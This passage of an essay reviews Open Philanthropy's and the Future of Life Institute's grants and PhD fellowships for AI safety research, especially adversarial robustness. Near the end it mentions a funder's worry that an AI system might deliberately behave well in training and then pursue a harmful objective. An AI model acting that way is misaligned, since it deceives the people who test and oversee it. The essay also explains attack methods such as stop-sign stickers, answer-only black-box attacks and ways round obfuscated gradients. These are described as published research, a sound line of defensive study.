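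He named two priorities for technical research, reward learning and reliability. Reward learning aimed for systems that work out what people want by interacting with them, and that act conservatively when they are unsure and a mistake would be serious. A reliable system would not behave dramatically differently in situations outside the limited range it was trained on. Most university research on robustness falls under reliability.

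Dewey's strategy was to build a research field. He thought transformative AI was much more likely to turn out well if people who had spent their careers on its risks had long worked together and criticised one another's ideas than if it arrived by surprise, when few such people existed. University departments already contained people with the right skills, but a student needs a professor who will supervise the topic, a professor needs students who want to work on it, and both need workshops where they can discuss it with other researchers. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to fund students, professors and workshops at the same time.

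By the time of the talk, Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants in this area had gone to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at a machine-learning institute in Montreal. It had also held a workshop for current and potential grantees and planned a fellowship for PhD students. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (Open Philanthropy, 2018) announced the first class. Grants for meetings could be very small, such as the $6,500 Stanford received in January 2020 so that experts could travel to speak at a safety seminar (Open Philanthropy, 2020).

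Dewey argued that getting machine-learning PhD students to start on the problems at once was among the best ways to prepare, even if time was short, because they already had many of the necessary skills. He was responding to the concern that training students seems slow for a funder concerned about the next 20 years.

He called the grants to professors "relationship-based". Open Philanthropy's interests were a little unusual and hard to explain, so staff wanted to talk at length with professors and students before settling on projects. It offered some professors small planning grants to make time for these conversations.

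### The grants to Percy Liang

Liang, who had received one of the 2015 awards, got a $25,000 planning grant from Open Philanthropy in March 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, the money let him spend significant time on its process for deciding whether to fund his group on a much larger scale. Open Philanthropy decided to do so two months later.

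Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a grant of $1,337,600 over four years, from July 2017 to July 2021, more than five times his 2015 award. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, and the grant would support about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy expected each student to cost at least $60,000 a year, so three would have taken at least $180,000 of the roughly $334,000 available annually, with the rest covering all other expenses, including any overhead.

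Liang expected to begin with one or more of four topics: robustness against adversarial attacks, verification of the software that implements machine learning, accurate estimates of a model's uncertainty, and using language to tell a system its goals. He thought his group could make progress on them that experiments would confirm. He also thought the resulting principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this would be much harder to evaluate.

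Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, but did not publish the details. It attributed the disagreements to differing intuitions and thought it might come to agree with him. Liang had already persuaded a doubtful Dewey once that a line of research was useful. Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of it. Open Philanthropy decided to leave the agenda fairly open and to debate the disagreements over the course of the grant.

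An open agenda offers little formal protection against safety work in name only, a risk that worried Open Philanthropy more after the 2015 grants. Liang had already worked on verifying learning software in the Certigrad project, so at least one of his four topics continued an existing interest. Open Philanthropy relied on personal contact rather than formal safeguards. It planned a thorough review with Liang about every six months and informal conversations about once a month, and said it was "highly confident" that he shared its interests and values. Karnofsky has explained elsewhere that Open Philanthropy designed its process to give the views of key individuals great weight in choosing grants. This method is weak because much of the knowledge stays with the people who had the conversations. Dewey later left his post, and Open Philanthropy gave him $175,000 for his own alignment project.

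Open Philanthropy was unusually explicit about how it would decide whether to renew Liang's funding. It would consider its technical advisers' evaluation of the research, Liang's plans, and how well his programme had brought students into the field. It was optimistic about renewing, and thought the most likely reason not to was that Liang might decide alignment research did not suit him or his students.

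Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years, a grant it later dated to November 2021. This came to $500,000 a year, about 50% more per year than the first grant. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy said it hoped the money would speed up progress on technical problems and build a pipeline of younger researchers, but it reported nothing about the first grant's results or students. It appears to have published no assessment of that grant. If it followed its own plan, the renewal implies a favourable judgement, but outsiders cannot tell whether that judgement was based on the research, the students or Liang's new proposals.

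The Liang grants covered robustness among other things, while a much smaller payment was for adversarial robustness alone. Under a contract that Dewey handled, Open Philanthropy paid Steinhardt, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 to reimburse their technology costs. They were studying robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", meaning kinds of attack that the defender did not prepare for. For example, a model trained to withstand small changes of colour may still fail if someone warps the picture. Open Philanthropy believed the work would speed up progress on worst-case robustness, but did not explain how that progress would reduce catastrophic risk.

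### Objections, and what would have counted as failure

A common objection in those years compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In an interview with Amodei published by the Future of Life Institute (2016), the host replied that if people could solve a future problem now, it would be strange not to. She allowed that planning ahead might have downsides. But the objection is largely about those downsides, and about whether anyone can solve such a problem so early. Karnofsky's answer was better because it addressed the timing by giving a probability that advanced AI would arrive within 20 years.

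Some researchers told Dewey that alignment was so closely tied to making AI effective that developers would solve it along the way. Dewey replied that if the field grew and the problems then proved easy, "that seems pretty good". His reply leaves out what the money and the students' time could have achieved elsewhere, and it doesn't settle whether the same research would have happened without philanthropic money. Karnofsky had conceded in 2016 that companies and other researchers might cover essentially everything relevant, which would make his plans superfluous.

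Luke Muehlhauser, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, admitted in 2019 that tractability was still uncertain. He told Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* that the organisation practised "hits-based giving", in which many grants may fail as long as a few succeed on a large scale. The journalist had mixed feelings about effective altruism and often found it too prescriptive and top-down. That criticism applies more to Open Philanthropy's choice of cause than to the Liang grant, which let the professor keep an agenda that the funder partly disagreed with.

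Hits-based giving makes the strategy hard to test, because any one grant is expected to fail. The 10% estimate is also hard to test, because it implies a 90% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2036.

Other parts of the argument would have visibly failed if leading professors had refused the money or their students had lost interest. The Stanford and Berkeley professors both accepted, and Dewey reported in 2017 that he had found common ground with researchers more easily than expected. But accepting a grant is only weak evidence of interest in safety. The number of supported students who kept working on safety problems after the funding ended would be better evidence.

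Karnofsky's four benefits also differ in how easily anyone could show that they had not appeared. Researchers can test a proposed defence by attacking it. But research meant as a stepping stone has no deadline for leading to something further, and almost any careful paper clarifies some desirable property of AI systems. Funders can measure the field's growth, and Dewey favoured growth as an aim partly for that reason, since nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future. He acknowledged that it might turn out to be the wrong aim. The number of researchers counted in the field would also rise if people merely relabelled their work.

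In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky looked for early signs that Open Philanthropy's giving was working. He named criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, which he described as the causes where its giving was most mature and had the nearest-term aims. The Liang grant was then less than a year old, so its omission is weak evidence about its progress.

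## Which PhD students did the safety fellowships support?

From 2018, Open Philanthropy also paid PhD students directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, so they could receive funding without being hired by a professor who had a grant. The fellowship was open to students in any country working on any topic within AI. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research costs, and all tuition and fees until the end of the fifth year of the PhD.

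Open Philanthropy looked for students with strong academic records and technical knowledge who reasoned carefully and wanted to focus their research on the long-term, large-scale effects of AI. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and to act on their own conclusions. Open Philanthropy also wanted them to become a community. It planned gatherings once or twice a year for the first four classes, but did not mention this plan in its 2022 announcement.

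The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* announcements, one for each class, except those in the last column, which are calculated by division.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
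| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, published figures that differ from Open Philanthropy's for two of the classes. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* puts the 2018 class at $1,135,000. Both 2018 figures are estimates, because nobody knew future tuition fees or exchange rates, and one may be older than the other. For 2021, Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000. Five is probably right, because Open Philanthropy wrote of four fellows but then described five. Counting five, the program supported 41 fellows for roughly $9 million. In the four years with published applicant numbers, fewer than 3% of applicants won a place.

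### What the fellows were studying

The table below counts fellows by research topic, using only the short biographies that Open Philanthropy published with the awards. A topic counts only if the biography describes it as the fellow's own research. Each fellow appears once, in the first row that fits. Fellows who wanted models to be robust or reliable, but did not mention attackers, unfamiliar data or guarantees, are in a separate row.

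| Research at the time of the award | Number | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 4 | Aditi Raghunathan (2018); Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave, Cassidy Laidlaw (2022) |
| Distribution shift or uncertainty | 3 | Julius Adebayo (2019); Dan Hendrycks (2020); Johannes Treutlein (2022) |
| Verification | 1 | Felix Berkenkamp (2018) |
| Robustness or reliability in general | 6 | Andrew Ilyas, Lydia Liu (2019); Frances Ding, Peter Henderson (2020); Zhijing Jin, Daniel Kunin (2022) |
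| Other | 27 | Noam Brown, Ruth Fong, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Chris Maddison (2018); Aidan Gomez, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Smitha Milli, Max Simchowitz (2019); Dami Choi, Cody Coleman, Stanislav Fort, Leqi Liu, Clare Lyle, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin (2020); Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu, Tan Zhi-Xuan (2021); Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Qian Huang, Erik Jenner, Lauro Langosco (2022) |

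On this count, four of the 41 fellows (10%) worked on adversarial robustness. Adding the next two rows gives eight (20%), and adding the general row gives 14 (34%). Berkenkamp is a borderline case because he wanted robots to learn in the real world with theoretical guarantees of safety, which is not quite the same as proving something about a finished network. The true share could be higher, since the short biographies may leave out much of what a student does.

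The other 27 fellows worked across much of machine learning. Eight worked on getting AI to learn or follow human values or goals. Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy described Coleman's research as reducing the cost of producing state-of-the-art models, and Gomez was looking for ways to scale networks towards trillions of parameters. The broad mandate allowed research whose most direct effect was to make AI more capable or cheaper.

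### Gleave, Andriushchenko and Laidlaw

Gleave, at Berkeley, studied attacks on agents that act in a shared environment, such as players in a game. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. An opponent usually can't alter those observations pixel by pixel, but the opponent's own movements are part of what the agent observes. An attacker can therefore train a policy purely to make the agent fail. If ν is the victim's fixed policy, α the attacker's policy and R the attacker's score, the problem is

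$$\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\alpha,\nu)\right]$$

The attacker here can do anything the rules of the game permit, whereas an attack on a photograph must stay within a small limit ε. According to Open Philanthropy, Gleave had shown that such "adversarial policies" exist and can defeat an opponent while seeming to behave at random. For example, a robot boxer that has only fought other boxers might lose its balance if its opponent lies down and waves its legs, although a person would find the situation easy. By 2022 Gleave was investigating whether policies that outplay people at one narrow task fail in similar ways. If they do, greater skill is not enough to make an agent robust.

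Andriushchenko, at the Swiss university EPFL, had helped develop RobustBench, a standardised benchmark for robustness. Without a common test, one team might report 60% accuracy under a weak attack and another 55% under a strong one, and readers could not tell which model was better. He had also worked on image fingerprints, short codes meant to let software recognise a picture even after small changes, including deliberate ones. Others had applied his research to checking the authenticity of content.

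Laidlaw, also at Berkeley, worked on attacks that a model's designers did not foresee. Open Philanthropy had earlier reimbursed Steinhardt and his colleagues for work on the same problem. Laidlaw also researched how a system should represent its uncertainty about what people want.

The timing limits how much these results can be credited to the fellowship. Gleave was already in his fifth year when he won, so unless Open Philanthropy renewed his award, it paid for little more than the end of his degree. His work on adversarial policies and Andriushchenko's benchmark both existed before the fellowship began, and Laidlaw postponed his fellowship until 2023.

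### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute launched a similar scheme with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It offered almost the same funding, covering tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 and $10,000 for research costs, for five years. According to *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), the institute would also refund short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. A separate fellowship supported postdoctoral researchers.

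In the first round, 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher from almost 100 applications (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). Five of the eight students (Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein) were also in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class, and the two funders split these five students' costs equally, which partly explains the low cost per fellow that year. The other three, Stephen Casper, Erik Jones and Alexander Pan, all listed robustness among their subjects.

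By the broad counting rule used above, five of the institute's eight students worked on robustness or distribution shift, a larger share than in any Open Philanthropy class. But such counts depend on a few words in the descriptions of students' work. Jones included generalisation across distributions in Anwar's topics, but Open Philanthropy's biography of Anwar did not mention it. Open Philanthropy's biography of Jin mentioned robustness, but Jones's description did not.

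The main difference was that Open Philanthropy asked only for an interest in the long-term effects of AI, while Buterin fellows had to work on "AI existential safety", meaning research to understand or reduce the risk that AI permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* counts verification to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause such a catastrophe in new circumstances. It does not count preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI more competent in general, though either could qualify as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. A student proposing Gomez's work on scale or Brown's on poker would have needed such a plan to become a Buterin fellow.

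The institute also required current PhD students to explain how the fellowship would let them switch into existential safety research, or continue it when they had no other funding (*Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*). Their advisers had to confirm that they would support the research, and fellows had to submit a progress report of about a page every year. By contrast, Bergal (2021) wrote in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, that students who already had funding were welcome to apply to Open Philanthropy's fellowship if the mission and community appealed to them.

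The institute's rules were better designed to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway, but they relied heavily on what applicants and advisers said. Students have a reason to play down other funding, and advisers offered a fully funded student have little reason to refuse a letter of support, whatever they think of the topic.

Six of Open Philanthropy's 11 fellows in 2022 described work on aligning AI with human values or intentions, compared with none of the seven in 2018. Open Philanthropy may have changed what it was looking for, but the available students may also have changed. Four of the six were also Buterin fellows, who had to work on existential safety.

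### What became of the two schemes

The 2022 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship was apparently the last. Open Philanthropy's grants database still listed only five classes in November 2025. Open Philanthropy also left the fellowship off a published list of programmes accepting applications, which had deadlines in 2023 and 2024. The nearest substitute on that list was career development and transition funding, which paid for education or projects that would prepare people to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained the change.

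The Buterin fellowships continued on a smaller scale, with two or three new PhD students in most years. By 2026 the institute had named 17 students in total, one of whom, Yawen Duan, it listed first under 2023 and later under 2026. The institute then decided not to take applications in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme's direction, and did not say when it would resume.

By then the institute was also trying to influence what fellows did after their degrees. New fellows had to agree to donate half of their gross pay to charity if they joined certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship, even on a safety team. The condition covered companies that, in the institute's view, were racing to build AI with general or superhuman abilities and were not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Open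 Philanthropy had left fellows to judge for themselves how to improve the outcome of AI.

### Paying the student instead of the professor

A student with their own funding can work on a subject for which their adviser has no grant. They can also change advisers without losing their income, although a Buterin fellow needed the new adviser's written support. Fellowships therefore let a funder support safety research in departments where no professor has applied for safety money. Independent funding matters most at the beginning of a PhD, before a student has chosen a topic, but Open Philanthropy described only six of its 41 fellows as incoming students.

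The fellowship also did not spread very widely. Twelve of the 41 fellows were at Berkeley and 11 at Stanford, two universities where Open Philanthropy was also funding professors. At least six fellows had advisers whom Open Philanthropy had already supported. Liang advised Raghunathan and Huang, Steinhardt advised Hendrycks, Ding and Jagadeesan, and Stuart Russell advised Laidlaw. In these cases the fellowship may mainly have freed part of the professor's grant for someone else. That could still have increased the amount of safety research, but the increase would have depended on how the professor used the freed money rather than on what the fellow chose to study.

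Unlike a fellowship, funding for a professor can pay for engineers and shared computing, and the professor can take on new students in the same subject after the first ones graduate. When a fellow leaves, the department loses their expertise, though the field doesn't necessarily lose it.

Judging what the fellowships changed is difficult because the funders chose students who were already interested. Suppose someone finds that fellows do safety research more often than other PhD graduates in machine learning. Let $p_1^F$ be the share of fellows who do such research, $p_0^F$ the share of the same people who would have done it without the fellowship, and $p_0^N$ the share among other graduates. Then

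$$p_1^F - p_0^N = \left(p_1^F - p_0^F\right) + \left(p_0^F - p_0^N\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the fellowship and the second is the effect of selection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 65% of fellows did safety research, 60% of fellows would have done it without the fellowship, and 5% of other graduates did it. The observed gap would be 60 percentage points, of which the fellowship caused five, or about two additional researchers among 41 fellows. In practice, nobody can observe what share of fellows would have done safety research anyway.

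Choosing for academic excellence adds to the problem, since strong students can often find money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy noted that Lydia Liu already held a Microsoft fellowship, and Lyle was a Rhodes Scholar whose place at Oxford did not depend on safety funders. The fellowship might still have changed what such students worked on, by giving them more freedom and regular contact with others who took the risks seriously. If so, the effect would be largest among fellows who were only mildly interested when they applied, but the selection criteria favoured strong interest.

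A fairer comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because they probably resembled the winners in ability and interest. The funders have not published those applicants' names, and the groups would be small even if they had. With 41 people in each group and shares of around 60%, chance would typically shift the difference by about 11 percentage points, enough to hide a five-point effect.

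## Which robustness groups did Open Philanthropy fund in 2021?

Before 2021, Open Philanthropy's grants to universities usually covered robustness as one topic among several. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.4 million to twelve researchers at eight universities for work specifically on robustness. The largest grant, $1,430,000 to MIT, supported Aleksander Mądry, whose formula for adversarial training much of the field uses.

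| Researcher | University | Amount | Month in 2021 | Investigator at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | by June | Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Olsson, Dewey |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Olsson, Dewey |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | — | Olsson |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | — | Olsson, Dewey |
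| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | — | — |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | — | Olsson, Nick Beckstead |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | — | Olsson |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | — | — |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August | — |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January | Olsson, Beckstead |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August | — |
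| **Total** | | **$5,374,413** | | |

(A dash means that the month or the investigator is unconfirmed.)

The first five people in the table were established professors. The other seven were early in their careers, including Raghunathan, who was a postdoctoral researcher. The professors received $2.72 million and the early-career researchers received $2.65 million. Mądry's grant was 27% of the total, and the early-career researchers together received about twice as much as the other four professors. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of Raghunathan's grant in July 2023, so the original total may have been slightly different.

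Eight of the twelve grants were between $265,000 and $331,000, and nearly all ran for three years. The repeated figure of $330,000 looks like a standard offer. Open Philanthropy's draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) limited university overhead to 10% of direct costs, and $100,000 a year for three years plus 10% is $330,000. Hein's $300,000 would fit the same offer if Tübingen charged no overhead, and Mądry's grant is exactly $1.3 million plus 10%. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, and it doesn't fit the grants to Schmidt, Brendel, Jia and Xie.

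Open Philanthropy estimated in 2017 that a student cost at least $60,000 a year, so $100,000 a year would pay for one student and part of a second. Mądry's grant could support a small team.

### Adversarial training and its price

According to MIT News, Mądry wrote a prize-winning doctoral thesis on graph algorithms and turned to adversarial machine learning after he joined the MIT faculty. Robohub's *Aleksander Madry on building trustworthy artificial intelligence* introduced him as a leader of an emerging field in connection with an MIT symposium where 40 students presented posters.

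Tsipras and Santurkar had been his doctoral students and are the first two names on *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The paper gives a simple case in which a model has to sacrifice ordinary accuracy to withstand attacks. The right answer is either +1 or −1, and one strong feature of the input matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are weak. Each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer.

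A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The shift of 0.03 then stands out, and a model that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can turn each shift of 0.03 into one of −0.03, which makes that model wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't turn +1 into −1, so a model that relies on the strong feature alone stays at 95% accuracy.

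Tsipras, Santurkar and their co-authors proved that no model escapes this trade-off. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a model's ordinary error rate is δ, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof covers only this artificial case, and real photographs may be different.

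*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) offered evidence that photographs contain useful but fragile features. The team altered each training picture slightly so that a network mistook it for another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained on it still classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, when guessing would have given 10%. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. On this view, a network is vulnerable partly because it has learned patterns that help it classify pictures but that people cannot see.

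### Proofs for larger networks

Kolter's group was known for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) addressed the problem that exact proofs take too long for deep networks. Most units in these networks output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on when it is positive. If an attacker can push a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 3, the graph of its output against its input is a bent line, which is hard to reason about across thousands of units. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line with the triangle that encloses it. At an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5.

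The triangles include outputs that the network could never produce, so the method is an incomplete verifier whose bound is quick to compute but too pessimistic. Wong and Kolter then trained the network to optimize this bound. For handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they guaranteed an error rate below 5.8% under changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel.

Raghunathan, then a student of Percy Liang, had worked on the same problem at the same time. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used a different bound, for networks with a single hidden layer, and guaranteed an error rate of at most 35% under the same limit.

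Neither method was practical for large photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter got further in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by treating the network as a black box. Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. A small change to the original picture hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change of total length less than

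$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and "length" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.64. With 99% of the votes it is 1.16.

The team used the method to certify 49% of test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of length up to 0.5. This guarantee is weak by everyday standards. A typical picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. The program also estimates p from a sample of votes, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

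### Breaking other people's defences

Wagner, a computer-security researcher, was known for showing that published defences did not work. The best-known example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Most attacks follow the model's gradient. If a defence first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The model appears robust, though a suitable larger change would still fool it.

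Athalye and his co-authors got round this by running the defence as designed but computing the gradient as if the rounding step left pixels unchanged. They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on some form of unusable gradient, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that held up.

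One of the six defeated defences was Xie's. It resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it, so that an attacker could not know exactly what the network would see. Wagner's group defeated it by attacking the average over many random resizings. The defence had come second among 107 teams in a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 to encourage new attacks and defences. Xie, then at Johns Hopkins, co-wrote the report on that contest, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

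Xie later turned to adversarial training on large sets of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), he and colleagues at Google also found that a modified form of this training made classifiers more accurate on ordinary pictures, so it was useful even to people building image classifiers who weren't concerned about attackers.

Hein's group at Tübingen tried to make such testing routine. Researchers often overstated the robustness of their own defences because they tested them with badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two follow the gradient and set their step sizes automatically, the third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last tries random square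 patches without using gradients, which helps against the kind of defence that Wagner's group had exposed. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with the package. In all but one case they measured lower robustness than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The RobustBench benchmark, which Maksym Andriushchenko helped to develop before his fellowship, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

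Brendel, also at Tübingen, had shown with Rauber and Bethge how to attack a model using only its final answers, which are all that most users of a commercial system can see. Their attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards the target photograph, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong.

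He was also interested in why models fail without an attacker. Cyber Valley's *Wieland Brendel neuer Forschungsgruppenleiter* describes his subject as the path to machines with human-like vision. It traces many failures to "shortcuts", statistical patterns that suffice for the training task but are useless elsewhere. In a well-known study he co-wrote, networks shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin tended to label the image "elephant".

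### Road signs, sentences and new photographs

The remaining three researchers had moved furthest from studying small changes to pixels. Song, another security researcher, co-wrote *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The team designed black and white stickers for a stop sign, optimising their effect across different distances and angles so that the attack would work in the physical world. In a drive-by test, a classifier mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in about 85% of video frames, though a driver would still have seen a stop sign with stickers on it.

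Jia worked on text, where there is no obvious equivalent of changing a pixel by 0.01. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), he and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage without changing the right answer to a question about the passage. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. He later worked with Raghunathan and others on certified defences, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). If an attacker can leave each of ten words alone or replace it with one of three near-synonyms, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions of the sentence. The team calculated the range of values these substitutions could produce at each layer of the network, so it did not have to check the versions one by one. On film reviews, models trained this way were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary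 training.

Schmidt co-authored Mądry's 2017 paper on adversarial training, but by 2021 he was at least as well known for work on distribution shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Schmidt also worked on Taori and colleagues' study of natural distribution shifts. Good Ventures nonetheless describes his $730,000 grant as support for research on adversarial robustness. Its record of Jia's smaller grant, *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, lists generalisation to unfamiliar data as a second subject.

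### The reason Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy published almost identical reasons for most of the grants. It gave Kolter's grant, for example, to support research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It did not explain in the announcements how this research would improve AI safety, or describe the projects. Open Philanthropy staff other than the investigators wrote the announcements, which the investigators and the universities then reviewed.

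Other publications from the time add very little. Open Philanthropy's July 2021 newsletter repeated the clause for the grants to MIT and Tübingen (Open Philanthropy, 2021). *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (Karnofsky, 2021) listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among the highlights of 2020 and used the same clause. Listing them under 2020 is odd because the grants in the table date from 2021. Staff may have decided on the first of them in 2020 and completed the formalities later, though this can't be true of all of them if the August grants followed the usual timetable.

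The announcement of Liang's grant in 2017 had been far more detailed, and Open Philanthropy gave a slightly fuller reason even for reimbursing Steinhardt and his colleagues $2,351. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had temporarily deprioritized its impact-evaluation work and expected little progress on it in 2021, so a later assessment was unlikely to provide the missing detail soon.

None of the three named investigators appears to have published a fuller explanation, so any account of their reasoning has to start from their other work and writing. Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve grants. According to *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment post for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team, she had joined by around 2019, when Dewey led the programme. Before that she worked on robustness at Google.

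She proposed a contest with a large prize pool in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, written with Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018). Defenders had to submit a model that could tell birds from bicycles, classified most ordinary pictures correctly, and never made a confident mistake. Attackers could submit any picture whose content was unambiguous. A model was broken if it confidently answered "bird" to even one image that all the human labellers had called a bicycle, according to Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018).

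The contest reflects a simple safety case for robustness, that a system people rely on should have no confident, serious failures, whatever it encounters. In 2018 researchers could not promise this even for a system that only had to tell birds from bicycles. If Olsson still held this view in 2021, she would have had good reason to fund people who search for worst-case failures. But the contest also deliberately moved away from attacks that stay within a small limit ε, and several of the groups she later supported, including those of Mądry and Kolter, had become known for work on such attacks. She may have thought that those groups were ready to move on, or that the small-change problem was still good practice.

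Beckstead, a philosopher by training who wrote his doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, wrote the account of alignment risk in the 2021 draft call for proposals with Asya Bergal. They worried that an AI system might behave well in training but pursue a harmful objective in new circumstances, with its abilities intact. A deceptive system might behave well in training on purpose. Someone with this worry could value methods for finding the rare inputs on which a system misbehaves, because ordinary testing would probably miss them.

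Beckstead and Bergal did not draw that link, though it is plausible. The draft lists four research directions (measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI), and adversarial robustness is not one of them. Open Philanthropy planned to ask applicants how their projects would help avoid the failures the draft described, and to examine the answers critically. If it asked the robustness groups the same question, it did not publish their answers.

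### What the choice of groups suggests

Open Philanthropy chose people who already led the field or had trained with those who did. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others. Those three and Santurkar, another of Mądry's former students, received 52% of the money. Jia and Raghunathan had been Liang's students, and Raghunathan had also held an Open Phil AI Fellowship. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which Brendel and Mądry wrote with Tramèr and Carlini, broke 13 published defences.

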